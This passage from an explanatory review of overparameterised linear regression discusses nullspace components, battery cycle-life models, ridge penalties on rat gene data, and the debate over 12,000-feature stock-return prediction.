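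Engineers often plot the fitted coefficients against voltage and interpret the peaks physically, which is risky when d is larger than n. Exact fits to the same data all agree on xᵀθ only for inputs x in the row space. They therefore all agree on a single coefficient only if the input with a 1 in that position and 0 elsewhere lies in the row space, which is very unlikely with 41 curves and 1,000 voltages. In the two-feature example, the data fixed the sum of the two coefficients but neither coefficient on its own.

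To compare two coefficient vectors θ_A and θ_B, Schaeffer and colleagues look for the nullspace vector v that brings θ_A as close as possible to θ_B:

minimise ‖θ_A + v − θ_B‖² subject to Xv = 0.

The solution is v = −Π(θ_A − θ_B). Adding v to θ_A leaves a difference from θ_B that lies in the row space and accounts for all the disagreement between the two vectors' training predictions.

With noisy measurements this condition is too strict. If the training curves vary only slightly in some direction, that direction is not in the nullspace, but moving the coefficients along it hardly changes the predictions. The relaxed version replaces the constraint with a penalty g on changes in the training predictions:

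minimise ‖θ_A + v − θ_B‖² + g‖Xv‖², which gives v = −(I + gXᵀX)⁻¹(θ_A − θ_B).

This removes a share 1/(1 + gs²) of the difference in a direction with singular value s. With g = 1, it removes 99% of the difference where s = 0.1 and 1% where s = 10. As g grows, the solution approaches the exact projection. For the battery curves, Schaeffer and colleagues set g so that the training error changed by 0.01% of the label range.

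### Different coefficient curves with nearly the same predictions

The simplest test uses 50 artificial curves with 201 points each. Every curve is a multiple of the parabola t², for t from 1 to 3, plus a little noise, and the true coefficients are all equal. The test fits the data with partial least squares, which compresses the features into a few weighted sums that vary with the labels and then regresses the labels on those sums. Like ridge regression, this method gives coefficients with no nullspace part. The fitted coefficients had a very different shape from the true ones, but the predictions were almost identical.

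In the noise-free version, all the curves are multiples of one vector p, so the predictions depend on θ only through pᵀθ. The shortest θ with the right value of pᵀθ is also a multiple of p, and its coefficients range from 0.18 to 1.6 times the true value. These errors do not raise the out-of-sample risk, because new curves are multiples of p too. Parabola-shaped true coefficients could have produced exactly the same labels.

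With g = 10, the relaxed method made the fitted curve nearly constant with almost no change in accuracy. The fused lasso produced nearly the true coefficients directly. It penalises the absolute differences between neighbouring coefficients and so favours flat stretches, which suited this case because the true coefficients were flat. Its fits can have a nullspace part, which the penalty determines.

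Schaeffer and colleagues then kept the measured battery curves but generated labels from known coefficients. The curves vary little between 3.2 and 3.5 volts, so the coefficients there have little effect on the predictions. When the true coefficients were all equal, partial least squares did not recover them in this range. Rescaling every feature to unit variance helped, and most of the remaining difference between the estimated and true coefficients was in or near the nullspace.

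When the true coefficients followed the average battery curve, rescaling amplified the noise between 3.2 and 3.5 volts and made the fitted coefficients there spiky. Prediction accuracy was about the same as without rescaling, so accuracy alone did not indicate which scaling suited the true coefficients.

### Predicting measured cycle life

For the measured cycle lives, Schaeffer and colleagues chose the regularisation strength by cross-validation. The table gives root-mean-square errors in cycles. The last row is for an earlier model that uses only the variance of each curve.

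| Model | Feature scale | Training, 41 cells | First test set, 42 cells | Second test set, 40 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused lasso | Original | 68 | 115 | 198 |
| Partial least squares, 5 components | Original | 83 | 116 | 217 |
| Fused lasso | Rescaled | 62 | 105 | 192 |
| Partial least squares, 9 components | Rescaled | 57 | 102 | 174 |
| Variance of the curve | – | 104 | 138 | 196 |

These models are regularised fits with clearly nonzero training errors, not interpolants, so the study shows the effects of directions in or near the nullspace rather than differences between exact fits. On the original scale, the fused lasso and partial least squares did almost equally well on the first test set, although only the partial least squares coefficients had many rapid fluctuations.

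The ranking after rescaling depends on a few batteries. Nine of the 82 test cells lasted more than 1,200 cycles, and partial least squares predicted these better than the fused lasso did. On the other 73, the fused lasso had the lower error in both test sets, at 76 cycles against 80 in the first and 115 against 132 in the second. The second test set is harder to interpret because its cells had spent longer in storage before testing.

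The fused lasso's coefficients are easier to interpret. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a negative peak near 2.4 volts may come from iron atoms in the wrong places in the cathode's crystal. The voltage and energy fit that explanation, but the curve's smoothness is weak evidence for it because the penalty favours smooth curves.

They also removed the nullspace part of the fused-lasso coefficients. The remaining coefficients were harder to read but made identical training predictions. These are the only two fits in the study with exactly equal training error, but they report no test error for the fit without the nullspace part. It is therefore unknown whether the part that made the coefficients readable also helped predict the lifetimes of new battery cells.

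Schaeffer, Droop and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of High-Dimensional Regression Coefficients by Comparison with Linearized Compressing Features*, studied linear coefficients when the label is a nonlinear function of the curve. They computed labels for 40 of the training curves from known formulas, such as the sum of squares of each curve's 1,000 values. The slope of the formula at the average curve, multiplied by a fitted constant, gives natural reference coefficients.

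Strongly regularised ridge and partial least squares fits came close to the reference for the sum of squares. Cross-validation chose weaker regularisation, which gave larger coefficients that changed faster from one voltage to the next, because the linear model approximated the nonlinearity using local details of the curves. A wiggly coefficient curve can therefore come from nonlinearity as well as from noise or the nullspace. The follow-up did not measure out-of-sample error because it used no test cells.

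### Rat genes and the ridge penalty

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, used data from 64 rats. The features are the activity levels of 3,116 genes, and the labels are ten clinical chemistry measurements. For each label, they ran ridge regression with many penalties and estimated the error by ten-fold cross-validation.

With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error was lowest at a clearly positive ridge penalty and much higher at small ones. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty tested gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements. For four others, an intermediate penalty was best, but the error near zero penalty was close to the minimum. So for nine of the ten measurements, a fit that is nearly the minimum-norm interpolant predicted about as well as any ridge fit.

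The gene experiment used only positive penalties, so the evidence for negative ones comes from a simulation with 64 samples. In it, all features were positively correlated with each other, all true coefficients were equal, and the signal had ten times the variance of the noise. The best penalty became negative beyond about 600 features and was λ = −2.3 with 1,000 features.

Kobak and colleagues also turned MNIST images of digits into 2,000 random features and predicted the digit's value from 64 images at a time. In 80 of 100 random training sets, all the singular values of X were well above zero, and the best penalty averaged over these sets was about −1.25. In the other 20, some negative penalties made XXᵀ + nλI nearly singular, and the error became very large. A negative penalty is therefore risky unless the smallest singular value is known to be large enough.

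They explain the results by the built-in ridge effect described earlier, in which low-variance directions shrink the fit while a few high-variance directions predict the label. They prove that adding q columns of random noise with variance nλ/q to any design makes the predictions of the minimum-norm fit approach, in the limit of large q, those of ridge regression with penalty λ on the original features. In a simulation with 64 samples and 50 useful features, about 200 noise columns were enough to come very close to this limit. They did not measure how much of each label the high-variance directions predict in the rat data, so their explanation of those results is an interpretation.

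If the built-in penalty is too strong, another remedy is to multiply the fit by a constant c greater than 1. Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, proves that this lowers the expected risk when γ is large and θ* is sufficiently aligned with high-variance directions. In the earlier design with 100,000 features of variance 0.01, the minimum-norm fit keeps only 9% of the signal, and by the limiting formula, multiplying it by about 9 lowers the excess risk from 0.83 to 0.19. The scaled fit no longer interpolates, because it predicts c times each training label.

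On the MNIST features, Freeman found that the best multiple had a slightly lower error than the best negative ridge penalty (p = 0.03). He also reports that scaling up helped on two gene-expression data sets, one with 248 leukaemia samples and 12,625 features, the other with 85 breast-tissue samples and 456 features. It did not help on the rat data, which he interprets as favouring a positive penalty. That interpretation fits some of the ten measurements, but not the five for which the smallest penalty was best.

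All the fits in these gene studies lie in the row space, so none has a nullspace component. They differ in how strongly they shrink the coefficients. The studies therefore cannot show whether the minimum-norm fit predicts better than other exact fits.

### Twelve months of returns and 12,000 features

Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models with more parameters than observations predict US stock-market returns better than simple models. In an earlier abstract, Malamud and colleagues state that forecast accuracy and the Sharpe ratio of the resulting portfolios generally rise with the number of parameters, even with minimal regularisation. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that return. Malamud and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a "remarkable ability to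 predict recessions".

*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) examines their most striking result. The model starts with 14 standard financial and economic variables and the previous month's market return. It turns these 15 predictors into 12,000 random features, each the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum of the predictors. The minimum-norm rule then fits the returns of the last 12 months exactly, and the forecast for the next month determines how much to invest in the market. The 12-month window moves forward one month at a time.

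Most of the predictors change slowly and returns are extremely noisy, so economists would normally expect to need decades of data. Nagel disputes that the model learned anything useful from its 12 training months, but not that the strategy performed well on historical data.

### A forecast made of past returns

The minimum-norm forecast at a new input x is a weighted sum of the training labels:

xᵀX⁺y = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, with w = (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xx.

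The weights depend only on the features, so the 12 returns in the window cannot affect their own weights, except that each month's return is also a predictor in the following month.

With thousands of random features, and apart from a scale factor and a standardisation step, the inner product of two months' feature vectors is close to exp(−2D²), where D is the distance between the two months' values of the 15 predictors. Past months that resemble the current one therefore generally get more weight in the forecast. Because the predictors change slowly, these are usually the most recent months. A forecast that puts positive weight on recent returns amounts to a momentum strategy, which buys after prices have risen.

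A simplified case can be solved exactly. Suppose the predictors move the same distance each month, at right angles to their earlier moves. If each move has squared length 0.25, the inner product is multiplied by exp(−0.5) = 0.61 for each month of separation. The forecast is then 0.61 times last month's return, and the other 11 months get no weight. If the squared length is 1, the forecast is 0.14 times last month's return. The strategy thus invests less when the predictors are volatile, whatever the returns in the window.

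With the measured predictors, the weights extend over more months. Nagel built a simple substitute whose weights decline linearly over the past 12 months and shrink when the predictors are volatile. It took positions very similar to those of the 12,000-feature model, performed about as well, and accounted for most of the model's abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond what market exposure explains. The substitute also tended to leave the stock market before recessions, simply because the predictors became more volatile then.

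### Two tests with altered data

In his first test, Nagel added a simulated component to the returns that made them tend to reverse, so that momentum would lose money. A model that learned from its training window should have reversed its positions. The 12,000-feature model still put positive weights on recent returns, and its abnormal returns on the artificial data were negative.

In the second test, Nagel randomised the predictors' monthly changes, which removed most of their information about returns but kept their persistence and the timing of their volatility. The strategy still earned nearly the same abnormal returns.

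The two tests are strong evidence that, with a 12-month window, the minimum-norm rule imposed a fixed weighting of recent returns that happened to be profitable. The critique applies less fully to longer windows, because with decades of data the same method could find past months that resembled the present one and average the returns that followed them. Nagel still expects the available history to be short compared with the number of possible nonlinear patterns.

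Other critics question how performance is measured. By Nagel's account, Berk objected in 2023 that the reported Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random draws of the features, which no single investor could have earned. Buncic showed in 2025 that performance no longer rises with complexity if one averages the forecasts over the draws before measuring it. Kelly and Malamud answer that averaging many small models in effect produces a complex model. Whether one averages before or after measuring performance matters little for the largest models, which are the ones Nagel tested.

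### Replies in 2025 and 2026

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) respond that the challenges have little bearing on the original paper's theory or empirical findings. They discuss how complex models learn in small samples, distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity, and propose a "virtue of ensemble complexity".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Nagel's results are consistent with the claim that the large model earned good returns on historical data. But his artificial returns are strong evidence against the claim that the model extracted information from 12 months of data, because a model that had learned the pattern would not have kept following a momentum strategy.

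*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (December 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that a model's out-of-sample performance can understate how predictable returns are. It derives a lower bound on the true predictability and applies it to ridge regressions with 100 to 20,000 random features. Returns could therefore be predictable even if a given model fails to predict them, but the bound does not establish that the 12-month model succeeded.

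Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, compares random-feature ridge regression with a forecast of zero. He derives a penalty threshold below which ridge regression cannot have lower error than the zero forecast, however strong the signal. Above the threshold, ridge regression needs a larger penalty to beat the zero forecast when the signal is weaker. If the relationship between predictors and returns drifts over time, it needs a stronger signal. When the signal is weaker in the test period than in training, ridge regression's performance relative to the zero forecast suffers more as the number of random features grows.

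These results are evidence against fitting returns without a penalty. Laguerre notes that return forecasts rarely explain more than 5% of the variance. If the best possible forecast explained 5%, the noise variance would be 19 times the signal variance. With 12 samples and 12,000 isotropic features, the minimum-norm fit would then have about 2% more excess risk than predicting zero, according to the earlier formula.

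Multiplying every forecast by the same positive constant changes the squared error but not the strategy's Sharpe ratio, so a strategy can profit from forecasts that have a larger squared error than always forecasting zero. A high Sharpe ratio is therefore not evidence of low excess risk.

### Whether the studies compared equal training fits

| Data | n | Largest d | Fits compared on new data | Equal training error |
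|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 41 | 1,000 | Fused lasso and partial least squares | No |
| Rat genes | 64 | 3,116 | Ridge regression with different penalties | No |
| Stock market | 12 per window | 12,000 | Minimum-norm fits with different numbers of random features | Yes, once d is at least 12 |

The battery study comes closest to isolating a nullspace component because it constructs two fits that differ only in that component, but it lacks the test error for one of them. The gene study has proper held-out errors for a nearly exact fit, but it compares that fit with ridge fits that have larger training errors. It therefore measures how much interpolation adds to held-out error, rather than how much held-out error varies among interpolants.

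The stock-market comparison involves exact fits with different out-of-sample results. If a smaller model uses a subset of the larger model's features, its minimum-norm fit is also an exact fit in the larger model, with zeros for the missing coefficients. It differs from the larger model's own fit only by a vector in the nullspace of the larger design. But all the comparisons use the same market history, and the main outcome is portfolio performance. According to Nagel's tests, a fit can also perform better in such a comparison because its fixed weights happened to suit the period.
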